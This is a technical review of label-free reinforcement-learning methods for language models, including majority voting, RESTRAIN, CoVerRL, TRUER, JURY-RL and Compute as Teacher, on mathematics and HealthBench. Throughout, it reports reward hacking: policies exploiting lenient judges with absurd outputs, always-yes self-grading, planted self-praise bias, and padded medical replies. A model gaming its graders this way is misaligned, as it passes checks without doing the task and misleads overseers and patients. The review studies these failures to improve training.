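In the AIME 2025 run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. This is a nearly pure case of wrong preferences, since only 0.8% of the model's responses were right before training. The researchers tried four methods on this model and test, including their own, which updates more cautiously on questions with weak majorities. All four collapsed, as they did for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 0.3%.

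Their own method addresses only sampling error, as they acknowledge. It matches or beats the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but that count includes the two in which every method collapsed.

### RESTRAIN: weighting every answer

*RESTRAIN* tries to stop weak majorities from deciding the reward. The policy writes 16 responses per question, and training differs from plain voting in three ways:

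1. Every distinct answer serves as the label in turn. The method computes a GRPO loss for each and takes a weighted average, with larger weights for more common answers.
2. If no answer has at least three votes, every response gets an advantage of −1, so the update makes all of them less likely.
3. A fixed weight scales each question's update. It comes from a frozen copy of the original model and is larger where that copy's answers agreed more.

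The developers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with additional training, on 14,000 DAPO problems. The table gives average single-response accuracy on four mathematics tests and two multiple-choice science tests.

| Model | Before | TTRL | RESTRAIN | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 19.2 | 30.6 | 35.8 | 39.6 |

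The 0.4-point gap for Qwen3-4B-Base makes RESTRAIN look closer to gold rewards than it was in mathematics. On the four mathematics tests, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1% and gold rewards 49.0%. RESTRAIN made up most of that difference on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions, where it scored 80.9% against 73.7%. Without the fixed question weights, its MMLU-STEM score dropped to 63.8% while the mathematics scores hardly moved, so the MMLU-STEM result may depend on how the model handles the multiple-choice format. The abstract's most striking figure, a 140.7% improvement on AIME 2025, is OctoThinker's rise from 2.7% with TTRL to 6.5% with RESTRAIN, a difference of about one question.

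A bigger concern is how sensitive the results are to the settings. The average was 51.0% with a threshold of three votes, but 42.5% with two and 43.0% with five. Doubling the penalty for weak majorities lowered the average to 39.1%, and doubling the width of the curve that sets the answer weights lowered it to 37.0%, below the untrained model. Someone without an answer key would have no obvious way to find the values that work.

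RESTRAIN has the longest stable run among the label-free corrections here. Plain voting collapsed after about 50 steps, whereas RESTRAIN was still improving after 1,500. Without the question weights, accuracy fell sharply after 1,500 steps. When the developers recomputed the weights from the current policy, training collapsed after about 100 steps, so the long run depends partly on keeping the weights fixed.

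### Outcome masking: no gradient through the answer

Ye and colleagues found that collapse under majority voting was concentrated in the final answer tokens. Their remedy still computes the reward from the answers but applies no gradient to the tokens inside the answer box. The policy can then raise its reward only by changing the text outside the box, mainly the reasoning.

They also replace the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the share of responses in the group that give the same answer. To make that share more reliable, they show the model pairs of its own solutions and ask for a short final answer to the original question. Eight solutions form up to 56 ordered pairs, so this adds many votes without requiring more long solutions.

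They used the same three models and MATH problems as in their comparison of majority votes with gold rewards. The table gives averages over nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. For baselines that collapsed, it again uses the best checkpoint. It also includes Co-rewarding-I, which takes its labels from rephrased questions.

| Model | Before | Majority vote | Co-rewarding-I | Outcome masking | Gold reward |
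|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Outcome masking scored within 0.7 points of gold rewards on all three models, and Ye and colleagues report that training was stable on each. When they trained on the test questions, outcome masking beat majority voting by 4.2 points.

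The soft reward has the same loophole as the vote, though. With many responses, its average on a question is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)^2$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always gives the same answer, right or wrong. A model that answers "1" to everything would still earn full reward. Masking only makes that policy harder to reach, and not impossible, because a solution often states its result in the reasoning before repeating it in the box, and those earlier tokens still receive gradient. Mistakes in the reasoning, such as dropping the negative root of an equation, also sit in tokens that training continues to reinforce.

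### Co-rewarding-I: labels from a rephrased question

In *Co-rewarding*, the moving teacher is a different copy of the model that supplies the labels, while Co-rewarding-I gets labels from a different wording of the question. The policy answers both the original question and a rephrased version with the same meaning, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for responses to the other.

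This can help when a particular wording causes the model to make a mistake. Suppose most responses to the original are wrong and most responses to the rephrased version are right. After the exchange, the original's responses get the correct label, but the rephrased version's responses get the wrong one, so the error has only moved to the other group. If the model makes the same mistake with both wordings, the exchange changes nothing.

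Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH reached 81.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for majority voting and 82.6% for gold rewards. On AMC, the corresponding scores were 51.2%, 49.1% and 54.2%. Training was stable, unlike the runs on DAPO.

Other groups have had less success with the method. In Ye and colleagues' comparison above, it beat majority voting on only one of three models. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tested it on five models that trained on the test questions. The method scored below TTRL on MATH-500 and AMC for every model, and it collapsed in three of the 30 combinations, as often as TTRL did. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *JURY-RL* (2026), argue that agreement across rephrasings usually only delays reward hacking, because a shortcut can eventually spread to every version of a question.

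### CoVerRL: one model as solver and checker

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has the model check its majority answer before training on it. For each question, the model writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. The model then reads a sample of the solutions that reached this answer and judges whether each is correct. If half or fewer pass, training skips the question.

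The model also trains as a checker, earning a reward for accepting solutions with the majority answer and for rejecting a solution with the least common one. When it judges a solution wrong, it writes revised versions and earns a reward for those that reach the majority answer.

The experiments used the MATH training set and the same three models as the outcome-masking experiments. The table gives averages over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. The last column gives scores when the model checks its first answer and may revise it.

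| Model | TTRL | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

The gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points that Pan and colleagues emphasise are measured after the model revises its answers. The gains for first answers alone are 2.7 to 3.8 points. Their main comparison does not include a model trained with gold rewards. As a rough guide, Qwen2.5-7B's first answers scored 76.8% on MATH-500 after training with CoVerRL, while Ye and colleagues reported 75.1% for the same model trained with gold rewards, but the set-ups differ.

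With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% during training, while TTRL's stayed at around 70%. Reward accuracy stayed above 90%, while TTRL's fell from about 95% to 80%. These results are the best evidence from any of the four methods that the labels themselves improved. Some of the rise in label accuracy probably comes from skipping questions, which makes the remaining labels more accurate without correcting any wrong majority.

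The checker is weakest on hard problems. After training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base judged 81.2% of MATH-500 solutions correctly, up from 55.8%, but only 48.9% on AIME 2024. It solved 9.8% of those AIME questions at the first attempt. If the checker was tested on those attempts, it would have been right about 90% of the time by rejecting every solution. In that case, it must have accepted at least 46% of the wrong solutions, even if it rejected all the correct ones.

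This may follow from how the checker learns. If a wrong majority passes the check, training teaches the model to accept the error. The correct answer often comes second in the vote, but the training examples contrast only the most common answer with the least common one. Shen and colleagues similarly object that the checker can pick up errors from wrong majorities.

### Repair or delay

The table compares the rewards on the earlier example, in which nine of 20 responses give the wrong majority answer, seven give the correct one, and four give other answers. It shows each response's advantage. The calculation assumes that RESTRAIN's weighting curve peaks at full agreement, and it leaves out the scaling of whole questions.

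| Reward | Wrong majority | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +1.11 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| RESTRAIN | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| Share of votes (outcome masking) | +0.77 | +0.10 | −1.91 |
| Gold reward | −0.73 | +1.36 | −0.73 |

RESTRAIN almost cancels the push towards the wrong answer, and the soft reward used with outcome masking also slightly reinforces the correct answer. But both still favour the wrong majority over the correct minority. RESTRAIN's protection also weakens as the majority grows. If the wrong answer had 15 votes and the correct one had five, RESTRAIN would still push down the correct answer, a little under half as strongly as plain voting does.

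The other two methods can break the link between a question's vote and its reward, but not reliably. Under CoVerRL, a wrong majority either passes the check and gets the same rewards as under plain voting, or fails it and gives the solver no update, so the right answer still goes unrewarded. Co-rewarding-I gives the original question the correct label only if the vote on the rephrased version happens to produce it.

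These four methods therefore mostly delay or limit the effect of wrong majorities. They do improve benchmark scores, and the delay is useful because, as Wilson and colleagues found, training on other questions can correct some wrong votes in the meantime. But the model must already answer enough related questions correctly for this to happen, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did not on AIME 2025.

Gupta and Joshi also list RESTRAIN, outcome masking and Co-rewarding among the methods that delay collapse. CoVerRL comes closest to correcting a wrong majority, because a model may be able to recognise a mistake that it often makes. To do so reliably, though, the checker needs a more accurate reference than the majority vote.

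### Buying true labels for selected problems

The most direct outside evidence is the correct answer to some of the questions. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested whether wrong labels cause collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, then used the answer key to remove the wrong labels and repeated the runs. Training on all the votes collapsed after some early gains, while training without the wrong labels stayed stable. Wilson and colleagues' runs, in which wrong votes did little harm, were probably too short to show the collapse.

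Not every wrong label is equally worth correcting. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a correction by the distance between the advantages under the true label, $A$, and those under the vote, $\tilde{A}$:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

In the group of 20, this distance is 8.2. If none of the 20 responses were correct, the true label would make every advantage zero and the distance would be 4.5. The measure is therefore higher for questions where the most common answer is wrong but a minority of responses are correct. On those questions, training with the true label stops rewarding the wrong answer and reinforces the correct one.

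Correcting labels gave the largest gains when the researchers used the answer key to pick the questions with the largest distances. Runs still collapsed when they picked questions at random or by how the answers were distributed.

In practice, the distance can't be computed without the true label, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers. The first uses the model's internal activations, response lengths and the distribution of answers to estimate whether the majority answer is right. If it is probably wrong, the second estimates how many of the remaining responses are correct, which is enough to calculate the distance. CARE keeps the majority votes that look reliable, obtains true labels for the most valuable doubtful questions, and discards the rest. Each true label it obtains also helps train the classifiers.

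With true labels for 20% of the questions, CARE beat TTRL on mathematics and logic problems and closed much of the gap to training with every label. But labelling 20% of 14,000 problems takes 2,800 human answers, compared with the roughly 170 that Shafayat and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. The most important comparison is with training on the labelled questions alone. Wang and colleagues report strong gains from that too when they used the answer key to choose the questions, so the unlabelled questions may add less than the comparison with TTRL suggests.

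### A checker trained on labelled problems

Shen and colleagues use labels from a separate set of problems, so the questions the policy trains on need none. Their method, TRUER, trains a language model as a "rectifier" that reads a solution, gives a short reason and scores it from 0 to 9. With $p$ the score divided by 9 and $c$ equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the rectifier earns

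$$1 - 2(p - c)^2$$

minus a small penalty if its reason contradicts its score. Its training gives extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, where popularity is misleading.

The rectifier then stays frozen while the policy trains. It checks a solution that gives the most common answer and accepts that answer if the solution scores 5 or more. If it clearly rejects the answer, it checks the runner-up. If it accepts neither, every response gets a reward of 0 and the question causes no update. In the group of 20, rejecting the wrong majority and accepting the runner-up would give exactly the gold rewards.

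The table gives single-response accuracy after training.

| Policy | Questions | Rectifier | TTRL | TRUER | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 (370) | Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH, hardest level | Qwen3-4B | 79.8 | 80.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AMC 2023 | Qwen3-1.7B | 56.1 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AMC 2023 | Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 59.4 | 64.6 |
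| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B | 20.2 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 20.2 | 24.8 | 24.7 |

TRUER did better than TTRL in all nine of Shen and colleagues' configurations. The most convincing result is for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. After TRUER, a single response was correct 73.6% of the time, whereas after TTRL, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on only 67.0% of the questions. TTRL had eliminated correct minority answers that were evidently worth keeping.

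Shen and colleagues needed only a modest number of labelled questions to develop the rectifier. They set aside 130 for the MATH-500 experiments, and for AIME 2024 they used questions from AIME 2025, which has 30. For the Llama policy on AMC, they reused a rectifier trained only on MATH.

In several configurations, TRUER gets outside help from a larger model as well as from labels, because the rectifier is larger than the policy. The larger rectifier closed 39% of the gap to true labels on AMC and all of it on AIME, while one the same size as the policy closed 12% and 28%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a stronger model's judgment. The labels clearly matter too, since training cut the share of wrong answers that the rectifier accepted from 52% to 18% on one set of responses.

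The policy could also learn to exploit a frozen scorer, as happened with frozen self-certainty. TRUER limits this risk by using the rectifier only to choose between the two most common answers, so a single persuasive solution can't earn a reward unless its answer is already popular.

### Proving the majority answer

JURY-RL, a method from Chen and colleagues, trains without human answers. It takes a majority vote over the policy's responses as usual. A separate system then translates the question and the majority answer into a formal statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the responses with that answer receive a reward of 1. The system checks only the majority answer, so it makes only one attempt per question.

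Lean can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement but not, as Gupta and Joshi point out, that the statement means the same as the original question. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct, and the rest were wrong despite having a proof. The system also failed to confirm 12% of the correct answers. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

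When no proof is found, the method assigns a fallback reward that favours the more popular of the remaining answers and slightly penalises the majority answer. In the group of 20, each correct response would get an advantage of +1.04, each wrong majority response −0.03, and each of the others −1.76. The fallback promotes the runner-up, which is correct in this example. But if the majority answer is right and the system fails to prove it, the same rule promotes a wrong answer.

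JURY-RL used the same models and training problems as the outcome-masking experiments, and the two papers list almost identical scores for their shared baselines. Averaged over the nine tests, JURY-RL scored 35.4% and gold rewards 35.6% with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The averages were 31.9% and 31.5% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and both methods reached 43.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. The tie on Qwen2.5-7B depends on one general-knowledge test, where JURY-RL scored 50.0% and gold rewards 45.1%. On the five mathematics tests, gold rewards led 48.4% to 46.9%.

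The proof check alone made only a small difference. When unproved questions earned no reward, the averages were 33.5%, 30.6% and 43.2%, compared with 32.6%, 30.9% and 41.4% for plain voting. Adding the fallback raised the averages by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Outcome masking, which uses no proofs, came within 0.7 points of the full method on every model. MATH may be too easy to show the benefit of proofs, because the majority is already right on most of its problems.

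Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer whenever the proof failed. This variant averaged only 28.3% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. They take this as evidence that rewarding an unverified majority is harmful even when a proof check comes first. But under their formula, this variant rewards the majority answer whether or not there is a proof, which makes it identical to plain voting. Its lower scores must come from something else, such as random variation or the choice of checkpoint.

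An outside check can be useful even when it is much less accurate than Lean. Gupta and Joshi cite a study whose checker used external tools, and only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Giving more weight to votes that passed this check beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but discarding the votes that failed made results worse. Every check of this kind needs a short answer to test, so it can't score replies to open-ended questions.

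## A reference answer written from many samples: Compute as Teacher

A model's eight replies to a question about blood-pressure tablets rarely share a most common answer, but combining them may produce a better one. In *Compute as Teacher* (CaT), first released in September 2025 and revised in May 2026, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the model to merge the replies into one reference answer, then reward the model for replies that match it. The method needs no human answers or ratings and works on both mathematics and medical advice, but for medical advice it relies on GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, to check each reply.

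### From eight replies to a reward

For a health question, a training step works like this:

1. The policy writes eight replies.
2. The anchor, a frozen copy of the model from before training, reads the eight replies and writes a new one that combines them. This is the pseudo-reference.
3. The anchor turns the pseudo-reference into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria.
4. GPT-4o checks each reply against each criterion. The reward is the share of criteria that the reply meets.
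5. GRPO updates the policy on the eight replies.

In mathematics, a program replaces the rubric and GPT-4o. A rollout earns 1 if its final answer matches the one in the pseudo-reference and 0 if it doesn't.

Jayalath and colleagues call the second step synthesis. The anchor doesn't see the question, partly so that it can't answer the question itself. In an early test on MATH-500, including the question changed accuracy by only 0.4 points. Besides the eight replies that GRPO needs anyway, a health question with five criteria requires one synthesis, one rubric and 40 short checks by GPT-4o, one for each criterion on each reply.

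Their worked example is a user who asks how to manage mild hypertension. The pseudo-reference recommends changes in diet, more exercise and a medical follow-up. From this, the anchor derives five criteria for a reply:

- It acknowledges the symptoms the user described.
- It suggests changes in diet and exercise.
- It recommends seeing a healthcare provider.
- It avoids giving a definite diagnosis.
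- Its tone is empathetic and appropriate.

A reply that meets all of these criteria except the one about diagnosis scores 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose one of the other replies scores 1.0, two score 0.8, three score 0.6 and one scores 0.4. The group mean is then 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.17, so the first reply has an advantage of +0.58, and the update makes it more likely despite its unwarranted diagnosis. Every criterion counts equally, so the point for a kind tone offsets the point lost for a premature diagnosis.

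Replies longer than 750 tokens also incur a penalty of −1, enough to cancel a perfect score. Jayalath and colleagues added this to stop the policy from raising its reward by writing longer replies. Because people supplied this rule, the health reward isn't derived entirely from the model's own replies.

### Results on mathematics and health

The experiments used three instruction-tuned models. For mathematics, they followed TTRL in training on the MATH-500 questions themselves. For health, they used HealthBench, whose 5,000 conversations come with grading criteria written by physicians. They held out 500 conversations for testing and used the rest for training and validation.

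The table gives scores in percent. "Synthesis" is the score of the combined answer that the untrained model writes from eight of its own attempts, and "trained" is the score of a single response after CaT training.

| Model | Test | Before | Synthesis | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | HealthBench | 35 | 39 | 43 |
| Qwen 3 4B | HealthBench | 39 | 42 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench | 29 | 32 | 38 |
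| Gemma 3 4B | MATH-500 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| Qwen 3 4B | MATH-500 | 78 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 42 | 52 | 56 |

The largest reported gains, 33% on MATH-500 and 30% on HealthBench, are relative to the starting score. Both come from Llama and amount to 14 and 9 points, respectively. Qwen gained 5 points on mathematics and 4 on health.

Synthesis takes eight attempts and a ninth response to combine them, so a single response from the trained model uses about a ninth of the compute. The trained model also scores higher than synthesis in every comparison in the table. But the same paper reports higher synthesis scores elsewhere, including 86% on MATH-500 and 44% on HealthBench for Qwen, which would put synthesis ahead of the trained Qwen model on both tests. The trained Llama model's lead on HealthBench is more secure, at 38% against 32% or 35% for synthesis.

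On mathematics, it isn't clear that CaT does better than majority voting. Llama reached 56% with CaT and 53% with the majority answer as the label, and each score has a standard error of two points. In the TTRL experiments, majority voting raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 15 points, about as much as CaT did here.

### What synthesis adds to a vote

Synthesis can produce an answer that appears in none of the rollouts, which a vote cannot do. On MATH-500, the synthesised answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of questions for Qwen and 7.4% for Gemma. On those questions, the synthesised answer was right 86% of the time for Qwen and 82% for Gemma.

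For Qwen, this means that synthesis was right and the vote wrong on about 4.1% of all questions. The reverse happened on at most 0.7%, so synthesis should be 3.5 to 4.1 points more accurate. This fits a separate comparison in which synthesis scored 85% and the vote 81%. The same calculation for Gemma gives a lead of 4.7 to 6.0 points, but the paper's main comparison shows a lead of only one point (75% against 74%). For Llama there was no difference, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at identifying the correct solution among several that conflict.

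Most of the improvement from synthesis depends on having several solutions to compare, rather than on the anchor getting another attempt at the problem or tidying up the answer. Jayalath and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen only one rollout to work from. The rewritten solution scored 80%, against 79% for the rollout itself. With eight rollouts, it scored 85%.

On about 1% of questions, synthesis was right when all eight rollouts were wrong. One such problem defines $F(z) = (z+i)/(z-i)$, starts from $z_0 = 1/137 + i$ and asks for $z_{2002}$, the result of applying $F$ 2,002 times. Applying $F$ three times returns the starting number, and 2,002 is one more than a multiple of three, so the answer is simply

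$$z_1 = \frac{1/137 + 2i}{1/137} = 1 + 274i$$

One of Gemma's rollouts got $(1+274i)/137$ for this division, and another got $1/137 + 274i$. The first set up the division correctly but carried it out wrongly, and the second started with the wrong denominator. Comparing the two results shows a reader which line to recheck, and the synthesised solution got the division right.

Some of these rescues would also happen by luck, because a ninth independent attempt sometimes succeeds after eight failures. The chance of this is at most 4.3%, for problems the model solves one time in nine. Nearly a quarter of MATH-500 would have to be such problems for luck alone to produce a rate of 1%, so luck probably explains only some of the rescues.

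But these rescues are of little use for training, because if none of the eight rollouts matches the pseudo-reference, they all get a reward of 0 and the question doesn't change the policy. For training on mathematics, synthesis beats the vote only when it picks the correct answer that a minority of rollouts reached. Suppose five of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and two are correct. Under the vote, the five wrong rollouts each get an advantage of +0.77. If synthesis finds the correct answer, the two correct rollouts each get +1.73 instead.

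Health replies can earn partial credit, so rollouts can still receive different scores when the pseudo-reference is better than all of them. Synthesis also had a clearer lead on HealthBench, where it scored three to five points higher than the best method of selecting one existing reply. The selection methods included asking the model to choose the best reply and taking the reply most predictable from the other seven.

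Much of that lead may come from including more content. The anchor is told to write a comprehensive reply that preserves every key insight, and HealthBench rewards this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified HealthBench's criteria and found that 76% of the weight is on criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer.

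### Why the gains stop

Jayalath and colleagues also applied synthesis to rollouts from the trained models. The synthesised response was barely better than a single rollout, because the rollouts had become so similar that there was little left to reconcile. If all eight mathematics rollouts give the same answer, they all get the same reward, whatever the pseudo-reference contains. Health rollouts that make the same points meet the same criteria, so their rewards hardly differ either.

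As under TTRL, this limits how far the method can improve a model, whether or not the answers it has settled on are right.

The anchor is frozen to provide a stable source of references while the policy explores, but only its parameters are fixed. All of its input comes from the current policy, so the pseudo-reference changes whenever the policy's responses do, a weakness that labels stored before training don't have.

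If the policy began to answer "1" to every mathematics problem, as SRT's model did, the anchor would receive eight solutions ending in 1, without the question. It would probably answer 1 too, and all eight solutions would earn full reward. If the solutions still contained working, the anchor might detect that it led to a different answer, so synthesis offers some protection that a vote doesn't. That protection is lost when a response is just an unrelated word and a boxed 1, because there is no working to check.

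On health questions, the anchor can keep a useful warning that appears in only one of the eight replies, and the rubric may then reward it. The anchor is much less likely to add a warning that all eight omit.

None of the reported runs collapsed, which is encouraging, but the mathematics runs used only 500 questions, and majority voting has also been stable on small sets. Jayalath and colleagues don't report a run in which the current policy writes the references. Such a run would show how much freezing the anchor helps.

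### Self-written rubrics against the alternatives

The next table compares HealthBench scores after training with different rewards. The model in the last column learned to imitate the pseudo-references through supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before | Self-written rubric | Physicians' rubric | Direct judging | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 43 | 39 | 39 | 37 |
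| Qwen 3 4B | 39 | 43 | 43 | 40 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 38 | 40 | 18 | 28 |

Models trained with rubrics they wrote themselves did about as well as models trained with physicians' rubrics. This is the paper's most surprising result, because the test uses physicians' criteria and one would expect training on such criteria to work best. Gemma scored four points higher with its own rubrics, but I wouldn't read this as a real advantage over the physicians' rubrics. The error bars cover only the choice of test conversations, and two training runs with the same reward might also differ by a few points.

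The pseudo-reference accounts for less than half of Llama's gain. Llama scored 29% before training and 38% after training on rubrics that the anchor wrote with the pseudo-reference. When the anchor wrote the rubrics from the question alone, the trained model scored 34%. The rest of the gain therefore came from having GPT-4o check criteria written without any sampled replies.

Self-written criteria did worse in another setting. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, to follow instructions such as length limits and banned words. They tested it on IFEval, where a program can check whether a response complies. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B as judge, checklists written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised the score from 73.9% to 82.4%, while the model's own checklists raised it to only 75.1%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the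 score was 84.0% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 81.0% with the model's own. Command R7B wrote its checklists from the instruction alone, so this setup is closer to CaT's run without a pseudo-reference.

Direct judging was a weak baseline. GPT-4o was instructed to judge strictly whether each reply was equivalent to the pseudo-reference. Two good replies about blood pressure are rarely equivalent, so most replies probably scored 0. The length penalty would then have been the main difference between their rewards, which might explain why Llama fell from 29% to 18%. A judge that rated each reply from 1 to 10 would have made a fairer comparison.

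CaT differs from imitation in more than its use of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models learned from references based on the original model's replies, whereas CaT generates new ones as the policy changes. The fine-tuning also did not use GPT-4o. CaT's lead of four to ten points may come as much from these differences as from reinforcement learning.

### What a rubric inherits from its reference

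A rubric can reward only what the pseudo-reference contains. If the reference on hypertension doesn't include a question about which medicines the user takes, no criterion will cover it, and a reply that includes one gets no extra reward. The reply may even score lower, because the question uses some of its 750 tokens.

Mistakes carry over too. One of the paper's example rubrics is for a physician who wants an admission note for a 71-year-old man with a stroke. The physician lists the findings but doesn't mention chest pain, breathlessness, fainting or recent falls, yet one criterion requires the note to record that the patient had none of these. Even if GPT-4o applies this criterion correctly, it will favour a reply that invents this information over one that keeps to the facts.

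Mahmoud and colleagues show that training on incomplete rubrics can make replies worse, even with a strong judge and a rubric from another source. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Training raised Qwen's HealthBench score from 21.2% to 30.8%. Three frontier models then rated the HealthBench replies from 1 to 7 without a rubric. Ratings for completeness rose by 0.84, but ratings for factual correctness fell by 0.42 and for conciseness by 1.38. The overall quality rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

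The average reply had grown from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. CaT's length penalty would have prevented some of this growth, though 750 tokens still allow roughly 3,000 characters. CaT's only health results are HealthBench scores, so we can't tell whether its replies also became less accurate. Having physicians compare whole replies would be more convincing.

### GPT-4o as judge and examiner

GPT-4o grades replies against the self-written criteria during training and against the physicians' criteria in the final test. If it tends to credit points that a reply only implies, the policy can learn to imply points instead of stating them, and the same leniency will raise the policy's test score. Using a different model for the test would have reduced this problem.

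Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect by training with one judge and evaluating with a panel of three stronger ones. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, so by the end most of the policy's apparent gains were not real. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

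The weaker judge also led to a worse model. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and then fell to 27.7%, although the training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, the score reached 31.6%. GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, so CaT probably had less of this problem, but nobody has measured how much less.

Weaker and stronger judges made the same kinds of mistakes. The most common was to accept a reply that met only part of a multi-part criterion. CaT's rubrics are prone to this problem. One example criterion, for a tuberculosis report, requires the patient's name, date of birth, gender, address, occupation, phone number, primary care physician and facility. Splitting it into eight criteria would make each check easier but require more calls to the judge.

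### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A judge's mistakes matter only if the policy learns to trigger them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and added 0.5 to the reward of any reply with a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. Training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4% without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1% with the bonus for self-praise.

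A bonus of 0.5 is large, and a real judge's biases are likely to be subtler. But even with a bonus this large, the policy didn't exploit every planted bias. A bonus for a particular format had no such effect on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model produced the format too rarely to learn that it was rewarded.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this idea into a prediction. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with judges that compare its answers with the correct ones. Some judges accept absurd responses, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of responses per step to get the pattern's exposure, which is the number of times per step that training will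 reward it.

Each step had 256 responses. If the policy writes an opening brace 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, training rewards the brace about 6.5 times per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only 0.3% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step, so the policy should learn to use the brace sooner.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this pattern in only six of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Few honest answers earn a reward on those problems, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones.

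The original policy almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

Medical replies may not need any such preparation, because disclaimers, reassurance and long lists of possible causes are already common in what these models write. If a judge gives them slightly too much credit, their exposure is high from the first step. Lyu's team didn't test patterns of this kind, but their method would be easy to apply before a CaT run. Physicians would check GPT-4o's decisions on a sample of replies to see which undeserved credits occur most often.

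### Models that check their own replies

To remove the outside judge, Dash and colleagues had the model check its own replies on the instruction-following task. The runs below differ in length, but all used checklists from DeepSeek-R1 except those where the judge was a program.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9 |
| Current policy | 400 | 55.1 |
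| Frozen initial policy | 200 | 73.8 |
| Current policy with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0 |
| Program with the true rules | 200 | 87.2 |

When the current policy was the judge, the same parameters wrote and graded the responses, so training could raise the reward by making the grading more lenient without improving the responses. The judge drifted towards answering "yes" to every criterion, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse.

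Freezing the judge prevented the collapse, but it also prevented the improvement. One likely reason is that a model that miscounts words when it writes will also miscount them when it checks. This suggests that replacing GPT-4o in CaT with a frozen copy of the policy could remove much of the gain.

The safeguards that made self-checking useful also brought back outside information, because the policy also trained as a judge on examples with known correct verdicts. Its judge training included its own responses where repeated checks agreed, and a penalty discouraged "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed part of the checklist. Even with these safeguards, the gain was about three points, compared with more than eight for GPT-OSS-20B in a longer run.

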